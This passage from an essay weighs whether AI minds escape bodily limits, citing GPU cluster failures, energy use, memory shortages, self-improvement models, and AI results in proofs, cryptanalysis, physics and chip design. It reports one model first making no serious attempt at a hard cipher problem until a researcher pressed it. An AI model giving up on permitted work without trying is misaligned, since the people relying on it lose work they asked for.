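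This is persuasive as history, and it explains why premise 1 can seem obvious to people who have never seen an argument for it. But an assumption with a questionable history can still be true. Information always needs a material form, as Hayles insists, and the transhumanist More concedes that a mind must always exist in something physical. It doesn't follow that information needs one particular form, since the same novel can exist on paper and on a disk.

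Her criticism is most damaging to talk of escaping the body, because a mind that moved from a brain to a computer, or between computers, would only exchange one body for another.

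## The case that machines have bodies of their own to maintain

A mind that moved into a computer would take on the computer's needs. Someone who makes this objection can accept substrate independence, and even expect machines to outthink people, but still deny that the machines would be free of bodily limits. On this view, an AI's body is a very large piece of industrial equipment, and the AI stops thinking if the power, cooling or repairs stop for long.

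### What keeps a frontier model running

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems of its time, is a file of numbers that does nothing until computers run it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes the equipment Meta uses to train such models. GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, sit in servers alongside fast memory. The servers sit in racks, and layers of network switches connect the racks into zones and the zones into buildings. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs several buildings.

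Distance already slows communication between GPUs at the scale of a data center. A message to a GPU in a nearby rack takes seven times as long as one within the same rack, and a message to another building takes thirty times as long. Meta's engineers have to keep GPUs that constantly exchange data within one building, though Bostrom's electronic mind could in principle be as large as a dwarf planet.

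A data centre needs electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts. In that respect it is more like Moravec's astronauts, with their life support, than his unprotected space probes.

### How often the parts fail

During training, thousands of GPUs work on one calculation in step, so a single fault can stop them all. Even if each part is reliable, faults are frequent because there are so many parts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on network software, gives the example of a network link that fails once every five years on average. Among 100,000 such links, one fails roughly every 26 minutes.

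Meta's Llama 3 is the best-known case. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta trained it on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and in 54 days the work stopped 419 times, about once every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Even so, the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, because software restarted the job automatically. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a review which found that dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time of OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model.

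Meta has since trained on about 32,000 GPUs with 95% to 97% of the time productive, as Salpekar and colleagues report. At 100,000 GPUs the problem came back. They put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes, and a full restart takes up to ten minutes, which leaves eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. (Other figures are lower. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at that size. If each server holds eight GPUs, scaling up Meta's own rate from the smaller job gives one every 50 minutes.)

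To limit disruption from GPU failures, Meta divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs. Each group trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly combines what it learns with what the others have learned. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts, and the rest keep training. In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay from ten minutes to three and raised productive time to 80%.

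Some faults are harder to handle because nothing visibly breaks. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports Google's estimate that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. Engineers at Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical faults to just seven machines, and finding the causes took from a few hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring numbers out of the model's two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Meta now looks for faulty machines by running identical training on several of them and comparing the results. Minsky expected computers to do similar routine checking, but people still do the hardest part of the diagnosis.

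Hardware also ages. *ReviveMoE* cites an IBM report of failure rates between 2% and 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the manufacturer. Without repairs, half the equipment would be out of use in about three years at the lower rate and in little more than one at the higher. Repair doesn't always solve the problem. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) notes that machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again, so its engineers keep them out of large training runs. Big technology companies have generally written off servers over five or six years, partly because newer chips do more work for the same electricity, whereas a human brain commonly lasts eighty years with no replacement parts.

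Even with frequent failures, though, a cluster can lose little working time. ByteDance detected 38,236 outright failures on 9,600 GPUs in three months, more than 400 a day, and still kept its cluster productive 97% of the time. Running a finished model also takes less upkeep than training one, because it needs far fewer chips and another server can take over if one fails. But a machine that is to keep improving has to keep learning, which requires the giant cluster.

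### Twenty watts and seventy megawatts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. An H100 GPU can draw 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts, as much as 3.5 million brains. The network, the other processors and the cooling use additional power.

Comparing the chips' power use with that of human brains is striking but rather unfair. A brain can't work without the rest of the body, which uses about 100 watts at rest, so the chips use as much power as about 700,000 resting people. Those people also need farms, kitchens and heated houses. The cluster is also educating many workers at once, which no brain can do.

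At full power, the 16,384 chips used to train Llama 3 would use about 15 million kilowatt-hours in 54 days. A human brain uses about 4,400 kilowatt-hours in its first 25 years, so the same energy would run about 3,400 brains from birth to the age of 25. That is a huge amount of energy for educating one mind, but people can copy the trained model. Spread over a million copies, the training energy comes to 15 kilowatt-hours each, about what a brain uses in a month.

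Each copy then needs more energy to run, and how much depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. There is also no agreed way to calculate how many chips do the work of one person. So we can't use the wattage of a data centre to determine whether a machine engineer costs more to keep than a human one, which is the comparison Moravec's argument requires.

Physics does not require machines to remain less efficient than brains. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), Yudkowsky estimated that each operation at a synapse (a connection between neurons) gives off about a million times as much heat as the theoretical minimum for a one-bit operation. If he is roughly right, engineers could one day build machines that are much more efficient than brains.

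### The memory shortage of 2026

Even a company that can pay for the electricity may not be able to get the parts. Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) summarises a forecast for phones and computers that the market research firm IDC published on 2 December 2026. AI orders and long-term contracts now take up about half of the memory makers' available capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, the average price of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, rose 47%, and the price of flash storage rose 63%. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. New production lines are due that year, but IDC expects their output to go to AI and other servers first.

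Phone buyers are paying for much of AI's demand for memory chips. IDC expects manufacturers to ship 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025, at an average price of $682. IDC (2025) attributed the memory shortage to chip makers moving production from ordinary memory to the more profitable kinds that AI data centres use. Some cloud companies have since secured supplies through 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026).

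The effect on phones is uncertain. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that IDC expects shipments to fall 12.6% in 2027, while another firm, Counterpoint, expects a 6% fall. Since August, IDC has also raised its forecast for the increase in phone prices in 2027 from about 7% to 16.5%. The pressure on supply is better documented. A third firm, TrendForce, reports that most suppliers of flash storage have already committed half of their 2027 capacity.

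So far, AI companies are winning the competition for memory because they can pay more than people who buy cheap phones. But if AI already has about half of the supply, buying all the rest would only double its share, and the speed explosion needs repeated doublings. Further growth has to come from new production lines or from getting more out of each chip. The earlier illustration of a speed explosion assumed a six-month wait at the factory, but in December 2026, expanding the total supply of memory takes at least a year and a half.

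Memory failures also caused 22.9% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, more than any other component. Some of the scarce supply must therefore replace failed memory before any can be used to expand a cluster.

### Benthall on hardware and data

The memory shortage illustrates a general argument by Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula that Bostrom proposed:

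dI/dt = O/R

Here I is a system's intelligence and O is the effort that goes into improving it. R is "recalcitrance", or how strongly the system resists improvement. If the system works on itself, O rises with I. With R constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. But R might rise with I as well:

dI/dt = (aI + b)/(cI + d)

As I becomes large, this approaches the constant a/c. A system ten times as capable puts about ten times the effort into a problem about ten times as hard, so it improves no faster than before and its capability grows linearly.

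To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which he takes to be an essential part of intelligence. He uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, and finds four ways to predict better:

- Calculate more accurately. Nothing can improve on a perfect calculation.
- Calculate faster. The hardware sets a maximum.
- Start from better assumptions. A system can't reach these by thinking alone, because they are by definition what it assumes before it sees any evidence.
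- Get better data. There is no known maximum here, but the data has to come from outside.

Once a system has improved its own software as far as it can, it needs faster hardware and better data to improve further. How hard those are to get depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. For example, a system that is brilliant at designing chips still can't get more memory if there is none to spare.

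This is true, but a maximum only matters to a system that is near it. Present software may be very far from perfect, in which case a machine could improve a great deal on the computers it already has. A more capable AI can also get resources more easily, because it earns more money for its owner, who can then buy more chips. Benthall calls his reasoning "not a decisive argument" against an intelligence explosion, yet he concludes that people who worry about AI should turn their attention elsewhere. That conclusion goes well beyond what his model supports. The model's result depends on recalcitrance rising in step with intelligence, and he gives reasons why that might happen but no measurement showing that it does.

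### Hanson's economy of small improvements

Hanson thought believers in an intelligence explosion were wrong about where improvement would come from. In his online debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008, he argued against the view that a single computer might go from below human intelligence to world domination in a few days by redesigning itself.

Hanson answered with a historical case. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand astonished professionals. This team seemed more likely than any other to pull far ahead of the rest of the world by improving its own tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community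 of people who make and use them. He didn't think the team had missed some vital idea.

Hanson had described the underlying mistake years earlier in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999). He argued that futurists imagine technologies far more self-sufficient than real ones tend to be, whereas people became rich through a worldwide division of labour. Excerpts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, contrast modern factories with living cells, which make most of what they need internally. Another post, *Is The City-ularity Near?*, makes a similar point about design. It argues that nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one vastly better than New York, because cities work by getting a great many details right. Hanson thinks minds also work this way.

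He was also suspicious of equations that include only two things that speed each other up. In a real economy, dozens of things grow together, each helping some of the others, and the usual result is ordinary exponential growth.

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart astonishing. He argued that better tools had left the engineers' brains unchanged, whereas a self-improving AI would be changing the mind that does the designing. That difference is real, but it is a better reply to the point about Engelbart than to the point about supplies, since an AI with a redesigned mind would still have to buy its memory from a supplier.

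Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Hanson's blog, is that a company such as Google can take ideas from everyone else and keep its own improvements to itself, so it doesn't need to be isolated from the economy to pull ahead of it.

Hanson thought that an economy of uploaded minds might double in size every week to every month, but he doubted that one project could leave all the others behind. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs would keep pace with each other than that people would keep pace with AIs.

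The transhumanist forecast could come true through a whole industry of AIs, mines, factories and power stations growing together, rather than through a lone machine. Hanson's argument leaves that possibility open. But the industry would then be what improves itself, and its growth would depend on the slowest things it needs.

### Which self improves

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is and where we should draw the boundary around the system.

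Whether a machine improves itself depends on where we draw the boundary around it. If we draw it around the model, the model doesn't improve itself at all, because a training run, with its thousands of GPUs and the people who look after them, produces the next one. If we draw it around the company, we have a business using its product to make a better product, as businesses commonly do. If we also include the memory makers and the power stations, self-improvement is hard to tell apart from economic growth.

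Salvaggio is mostly concerned with information. An improving system needs some signal of what counts as better, and in programming a computer can often check that automatically. He compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker and produces a howl. As evidence he cites a 2026 study in which AI agents received research questions from new papers they had not seen, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments, but they persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. If he is right, a self-improving system depends on the outside world for fresh ideas and judgement as well as for hardware.

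Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak recursion" from "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make more iron and railways carried the rails for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. Weak recursion in AI can be very fast, but it is limited by the capital its builders can raise.

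These boundaries help in assessing the claim that a machine can redesign its own hardware, because the word "own" makes a supply chain that crosses several countries sound like part of the machine. They don't settle how quickly AI will improve, since a model that writes excellent training software for its successor speeds up improvement whether or not we call the successor the same self.

### A body that people can rebuild while it runs

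Transhumanists have a good reply to this argument: machines may have bodies, but those bodies are much better than human ones. Engineers can replace an industrial body part by part, enlarge it, and move the software that runs on it elsewhere.

Meta's cluster keeps spare GPUs ready to replace failed ones, and thousands of GPUs can drop out and rejoin while the rest continue training. Meta can also add buildings over time. Surgeons cannot restart a tenth of a patient's brain while the patient keeps thinking, or expand it by connecting a second brain.

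Moving a model is easier still. A model with two trillion numbers, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a single disk and can be sent by cable. If a fire destroyed the data centre, the model's owner could run a copy in another one, but only if that one had enough free chips to serve as the model's body.

An industrial body is also less self-sufficient than a living one. A person's body makes new skin from food, but a data centre needs replacement chips from factories elsewhere. Those factories depend on other factories, and at present people do most of the work. Without world trade, a frontier model could run only as long as its spare parts lasted, whereas a person could survive on a farm.

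Much of the transhumanist claim still holds for an individual machine mind. Such a mind doesn't need to keep any particular body alive, since it can outlast every piece of hardware it has run on. It doesn't need to do its own maintenance either, as long as somebody finds the work worth paying for. Minsky and Moravec were right that this would be an enormous advantage over a creature that dies when one organ fails.

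The claim fails for the population of machines as a whole. More minds, or larger ones, need more chips, and some of each year's production has to replace old chips. If servers last five years, their owner has to replace a fifth of the fleet every year to keep it the same size. A factory that makes enough servers each year to equal 30% of the present fleet would therefore enlarge it by only 10% in the first year. An AI could avoid this limit for a while by getting more out of the chips it already has, and for longer if it could also build the factories.

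## How far AI has got without a body

Factories may limit how fast machine minds could multiply. A separate question is whether a machine with no living body and little contact with the physical world can become generally capable at all. Alan Turing suggested a way to find out in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory.

Turing first imagined building a whole artificial person, with cameras, microphones, wheels and mechanical hands. To learn for itself, it would have to roam the countryside, which would be dangerous for the public, and it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport. He thought this was probably the surest way to make a thinking machine, but much too slow. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do with hardly any body, with at most organs of sight, speech and hearing. He suggested trying it on games, learning languages,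 translation, cryptography and mathematics.

Games and cryptography appealed to him because they need little contact with the outside world. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of the five because it is the most human, but he suspected it depended too much on the senses and moving around to be feasible.

Chess is a poor test of whether intelligence needs a body. Turing chose it because a body would hardly matter, and a computer beat the world champion in 1997. Language is a better test, and Turing was too pessimistic about whether machines could learn it without a body. Language models learned to converse and translate mainly from text, without moving around.

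### Proofs that a computer can check

Of the fields on Turing's list, AI has got furthest in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and that OpenAI released its own proof a few hours later.

The conjecture, written VP ≠ VNP, is about two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of many more products, with more than six billion for a 13-by-13 table, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for the determinant. Nobody had found a comparable one for the permanent, although the only difference is the minus signs, and Valiant conjectured that there isn't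 one.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). An algebraic circuit is a calculation built from additions and multiplications, which can reuse its intermediate results. VP contains, roughly, the problems that such circuits can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the size of the table. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. Anthropic's proof establishes that for large n a circuit for the permanent needs at least

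2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

steps, where c is some constant above 0. A fixed power of n, such as n^k, can be written as 2^(k log n) if the logarithms are to base 2. However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) multiplied by c eventually overtakes k log n. No fixed power is enough, so the permanent is not in VP.

OpenAI's version is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) says in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2^n steps. The true number of steps needed may therefore be far higher than either proof requires.

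An internal research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the first proof, which divides the problem into two cases. An argument about the rank of matrices (how many of their rows are independent) settles one case. The proof settles the other by diagonalization, a nineteenth-century technique for constructing something that differs from every entry on a list in at least one place. Many mathematicians had expected the answer to come from a long-running programme based on algebraic geometry, but neither company's proof uses it.

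Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Lean version has passed three independently written checkers. Aaronson says this certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal normally requires.

The next day OpenAI released nine more papers, including one about multiplying matrices, which is most of what AI systems do when they run. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. OpenAI proved that the lowest possible exponent is 2.25, so doubling the size of a large matrix would multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. Root.cz notes that whether this makes real computers faster will depend on how well engineers can implement it, but a machine has still settled a basic question about its own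 main operation without physically handling anything.

### A broken signature scheme

Turing thought cryptography might be the most rewarding of his five fields. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital messages so that the recipient can verify who sent them. HAWK's designers had entered it in a US government competition for schemes that would stay secure against quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

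HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how several copies of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview worked on the problem together, reading the literature and running experiments. One copy considered the key idea but rejected it too soon. A second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

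Experts had expected an attack on a small version of HAWK to take 2⁶⁴ steps, but the new method takes 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, though they are much weaker than their designers intended. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice about managing the project. Leiden University, one of whose researchers had helped design HAWK, also reported the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

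Mythos also improved an attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The simplified form has 7 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The model did all the cryptography, but a person had to push it to pursue a hard result. At first it made no serious attempt and wrote that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and need encouragement, and later sent three more messages insisting on a hard, publishable result and refusing to let it switch to another cipher.

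The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack, because researchers could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Nobody can run the AES attack, since it would require the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. Mythos found the AES attack in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

### Fifty physics calculations

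Turing compared the codebreaker to the physicist, with the cipher as the laws of nature and the intercepted messages as the evidence, but he thought physics would be harder for a machine. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems that would each take a world expert about a day or less. Most were variations on recent papers. One expert, for example, spent about a day adapting a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four.

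Each problem had a definite answer that was hard to guess. Where the answer was a formula, Chandra and colleagues asked for its value with particular numbers filled in, so that a computer could mark it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46. The markers at first thought Astra had made several more mistakes, but when they checked with the experts, they learned that the errors were in the experts' solutions.

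Without web access, Astra still solved 46 problems. Some problems use notation that a person would have to look up in a particular paper, so the models must have memorised much of the physics literature. Weaker models sometimes copied from it carelessly. In the black hole problem, two used the published five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. Each model took the test only once, so differences of a few problems may not mean much.

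Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, found less impressive results when they changed the theoretical assumptions behind published work and asked the models what would follow. Without outside help, the best of five models solved 32 of 43 such problems and the worst solved 8. Tools helped most of the models, but conceptual errors and gaps in their arguments remained. Zhang and colleagues marked the separate parts of each problem, whereas Chandra and colleagues marked only the final answer, which a model can get right without being able to justify it.

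These were also calculations that somebody else had thought worth doing. Chandra and colleagues say that choosing a good problem is a large part of physics, and that current agents (AI systems that work through tasks on their own) lack physicists' "taste". When asked to propose new problems, the agents dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They are also bad at noticing when a problem is too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. The AI research agents that Salvaggio described had much the same trouble. Chandra and colleagues admit that their remarks about taste come from experience and conversation, not measurement.

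Turing's list included neither physics nor most ordinary software work. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that rewrote a 500,000-line program in another programming language in under two weeks, and others that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs. AI without a body can therefore now do a wide range of intellectual work, especially where someone has set the problem and a computer can test the answer.

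### What models know about touch and movement

If thinking depends on a body, the effects should be easiest to find in concepts that people learn through their bodies. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, looked for these effects using surveys in which people had rated about 4,400 words. The ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant a word's meaning is and how much people experience it by smell or through actions of the leg. The researchers gave the same instructions to the language models GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini.

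The researchers then compared each model's ratings with those of individual people. They counted a model as matching people unless they found good evidence that it agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

| Type of rating | Number of ratings | Matches across all four models | Matches for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about a particular sense or movement | 7 | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
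| Senses | 6 | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The matches become rarer as the ratings become more physical, as theories of embodiment would predict. But every match for the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which had learned from images as well as text. For touch, and for actions of the hand and arm, GPT-4 agreed with individual people better than they agreed with one another, although it has never had a hand. (Individual people are a fairly easy standard to beat, since anyone's ratings include some odd choices. A model that gives the typical answer will often be closer to each person than another person would be.)

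GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly in the ratings most closely connected with sight. The strength of that connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26% when Xu and colleagues compared Gemini with the text-only PaLM. Training on pictures therefore seems to help, but the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways, and the companies had published few details of the training.

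Newer models show a different pattern. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into types such as bodily experience, emotion, social life and word association. The models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. The closest match had a correlation of 0.37 with human answers, where 1 is perfect agreement, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

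When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate how strongly words were connected with colour, touch, emotion and so on, the best correlation rose to 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people, and larger models did do better. So the models contain a good deal of information about how people experience things but don't use it in the same way when they aren't asked for it directly. The models' answers also resemble each other much more than they resemble people's.

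This evidence supports the view that models think differently from people. It is weaker evidence that they think badly, because an engineer can design a processor without associating "justice" with the usual feelings.

Knowing how people rate the word "throw" is also very different from being able to throw. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was easier to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because movement and sight had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a very short time. If he was right, machines struggle with physical skill because it is inherently difficult, which people overlook because it comes to them without effort.

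AI companies have started to measure how well models can control machines. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs on Drone-Bench, which tests whether AI models can use a flying drone. Genewein and colleagues think that how AI can act on the world will matter greatly, but they leave progress in robotics out of their forecast. Clumsy robots would be a problem for the transhumanist argument mostly in manufacturing, because a model that couldn't fly a drone might still design a better motor for one.

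### Missing bodies or missing feedback

One explanation for these weaknesses is that the models lack bodies. Another is that they lack feedback on whether their work is any good. Lean provides that feedback for proofs, and running an attack provides it for cryptography. Nothing comparable exists for judging whether a physics problem is interesting.

The poor taste that Chandra and colleagues describe fits the second explanation better. Choosing a problem in theoretical physics involves no touching or walking, so it isn't obvious how a body would help. A follower of Dreyfus could answer that a sense of what matters comes from having needs and living among other people, and that a machine would never gain that sense from having its choices graded. But Mythos did good work on AES once somebody kept telling it which results were worth having, which suggests that at least some of the missing judgement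 can come from outside the machine.

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested the effect of feedback on bodily concepts. They further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on people's ratings of how strongly they experience words through different senses and movements. They then compared which words the model and people treated as similar. Although the model still had no body, its agreement with people on English words rose from 0.192 to 0.724, where 1 would be perfect.

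The model had learned more than a list of answers, since its agreement on English words reached 0.577 after training only on Dutch ratings. Those ratings covered only the senses, yet its agreement about movement also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on similar information written as questions and answers helped much less, and it didn't help at all for several senses and movements. This kind of feedback can close much of the gap on one test without giving the model an understanding it can apply elsewhere.

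Feedback doesn't fully replace a body, because the ratings came from people who had bodies. Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that a machine can acquire some of this knowledge second-hand. Xu and colleagues suggest that models may know so little about movement because people write about their movements less often than about what they see, or because understanding movement requires doing it. Wu and colleagues' experiment can't show which explanation is right.

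A better experiment would start with four identical copies of a model:

- The first would propose research problems in physics, and physicists would mark them.
- The second would control a robot that has to keep itself charged and undamaged, with no marking by people.
- The third would receive recordings from the robot's cameras and sensors but control nothing.
- The fourth would get no further training.

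All four would then propose problems in a field none of them had practised, and experts would judge the proposals without knowing which copy each came from. If only the first copy improved, feedback would be the better explanation. If only the second did, that would be strong evidence that a body matters even for abstract thought. If the second and third improved equally, the models would have lacked sensory information, which cameras can provide without a body. The unfamiliar field matters because, as Wu and colleagues found, a model can do well on the task it trained for and gain little on a closely related one.

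### Borrowed experience

No current language model shows what a mind could achieve if nobody had ever had a body. Its training text comes from people who learned what "heavy", "hot" and "near" mean by lifting, touching and walking. One of the 50 physics problems asks about air or water flowing over a flat plate. The model can solve it by simulation because people who worked with real fluids discovered the equations. The attack on HAWK also began with a theorem that human researchers had proved.

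Human engineers also inherit nearly everything they know, and this is not held against them. But they need far less text than GPT-3 did. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read the text it learned from. People may be able to learn from so much less because they have direct experience. If so, a body would make learning much more efficient without being indispensable to it.

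The more serious worry is that the human experience AI systems learn from might eventually not be enough. If there is an "abstraction barrier" of the kind Lerchner proposed, AI systems could combine human ideas in endless new ways but would still need people, or some direct contact with the world, for any new idea as basic as energy or temperature.

The 2026 results don't settle this. The proof of VP ≠ VNP took a route human experts had not expected, but its main tools, including diagonalization, were human inventions. In the AES attack, Mythos devised a way of labelling the cipher's data that doesn't depend on a value the attacker would otherwise have to guess from 256 possibilities, and named it the "Möbius Bridge". The idea is certainly new, but it is hard to say whether it is fundamentally new. Root.cz points out that several of the recent mathematical results share a framework based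 on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. It concludes that AI seems to be creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. If that is right, either the barrier is not very high or it lies outside mathematics.

Mathematics is also where a barrier to forming new concepts without a body would be easiest to get past. A system can invent a definition, try to prove something with it, and use a proof checker to reject the failures, all without human text or contact with the physical world. To test a new idea about materials, somebody or something has to make the material and measure it. Designing a better processor from known kinds of transistor may require no new basic concepts, but the transistor itself came out of experiments on real crystals.

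## How much of its own hardware AI now designs and makes

Once people know how to make a transistor, arranging billions of them into a processor is mostly desk work, and AI systems now do a fair amount of it. Google, OpenAI and a start-up called Architect Labs have used AI for different parts of designing chips that run AI. Nearly everything that happens after the design reaches the factory still depends on people.

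### From an idea to a working chip

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. Architects then plan its main parts, deciding for example how many arithmetic units it has and how they connect to the memory. Engineers write the detailed design as logic code, in a language such as Verilog. Each piece of this code corresponds to a set of circuits, and all the pieces run at once, whereas an ordinary program runs one line after another (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Verification is the search for errors in the design. Layout turns the code into a blueprint that fixes the size and position of every transistor. At tape-out, the company sends this blueprint to the factory.

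The factory builds the circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. During packaging, each finished chip is mounted next to its memory and the two are wired together. Technicians then install the packaged chips in servers, and a data centre supplies the power.

Conventional chip development takes two to three years before manufacturing starts, according to Fudzilla. AI could shorten that time considerably, but by different amounts at each stage.

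### People still choose the architecture

Jalapeño, the chip OpenAI unveiled in June 2026 for running language models, shows what an architectural decision involves. A language model first reads a prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer piece by piece, which mostly means fetching numbers from memory. A company could make a separate chip for each job. Shan, Xie and Nanos explain in *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026) that OpenAI's engineers made one chip for both because the mix of work keeps changing and a fixed stock of specialised chips could sit idle.

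This was a bet on what people would want AI to do when the chips arrived. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) argues that AI could take over such decisions too. An automated system could evaluate thousands of candidate designs in weeks, where a human team needs months or years, and with a shorter design cycle architects would not have to predict so far ahead. Faster design would shorten the forecast only by the design time saved. Most of Jalapeño's production is due about two years after its tape-out, so even an architect who worked instantly would have to guess about two years ahead.

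An AI architect would also need a way to test its ideas before a factory made them. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI has a simulator that predicts Jalapeño's performance to within 5%. Practising on it might teach an AI a lot about similar chips. The simulator would help less with a radically different chip, because somebody would first have to work out how to simulate that chip.

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* notes that OpenAI has not said AI invented Jalapeño's architecture. Architect Labs says its system can explore architectures, but two people wrote the specification for its first chip.

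### Logic code and arithmetic circuits

AI has made more progress with writing logic code, which is close to ordinary programming. In 2023, researchers at New York University's engineering school designed a chip by chatting with GPT-4, which wrote the Verilog code. A factory then made the chip.

Two years later Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One of its proposals removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Engineers checked the change and accepted it for a coming generation. Since Google trains Gemini on TPUs, this was a small case of a model improving the hardware of its successors. However, the AlphaEvolve paper reports that a standard tool used later in the design process independently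 found the same saving, so the finished chip may have gained nothing from AlphaEvolve's proposal.

OpenAI's results with Jalapeño are more substantial. Tom's Hardware lists what the AI-assisted circuits gained over human designs:

| Part of the chip | Gain |
|---|---|
| Multiplier for BF16, a 16-bit number format | 56% better |
| Dot-product block for 4-bit numbers | 21% better |
| Accumulator for 32-bit numbers | 10% better |
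| Matrix units | 10% smaller |
| SIMD units, which apply one instruction to many numbers | 8% smaller |

"Better" here refers to some measure of power, performance and area, but ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report from the conference where OpenAI presented the figures, doesn't specify which measure. The reduction in area is easier to interpret. If each matrix unit is 10% smaller, about 11% more fit in the same space.

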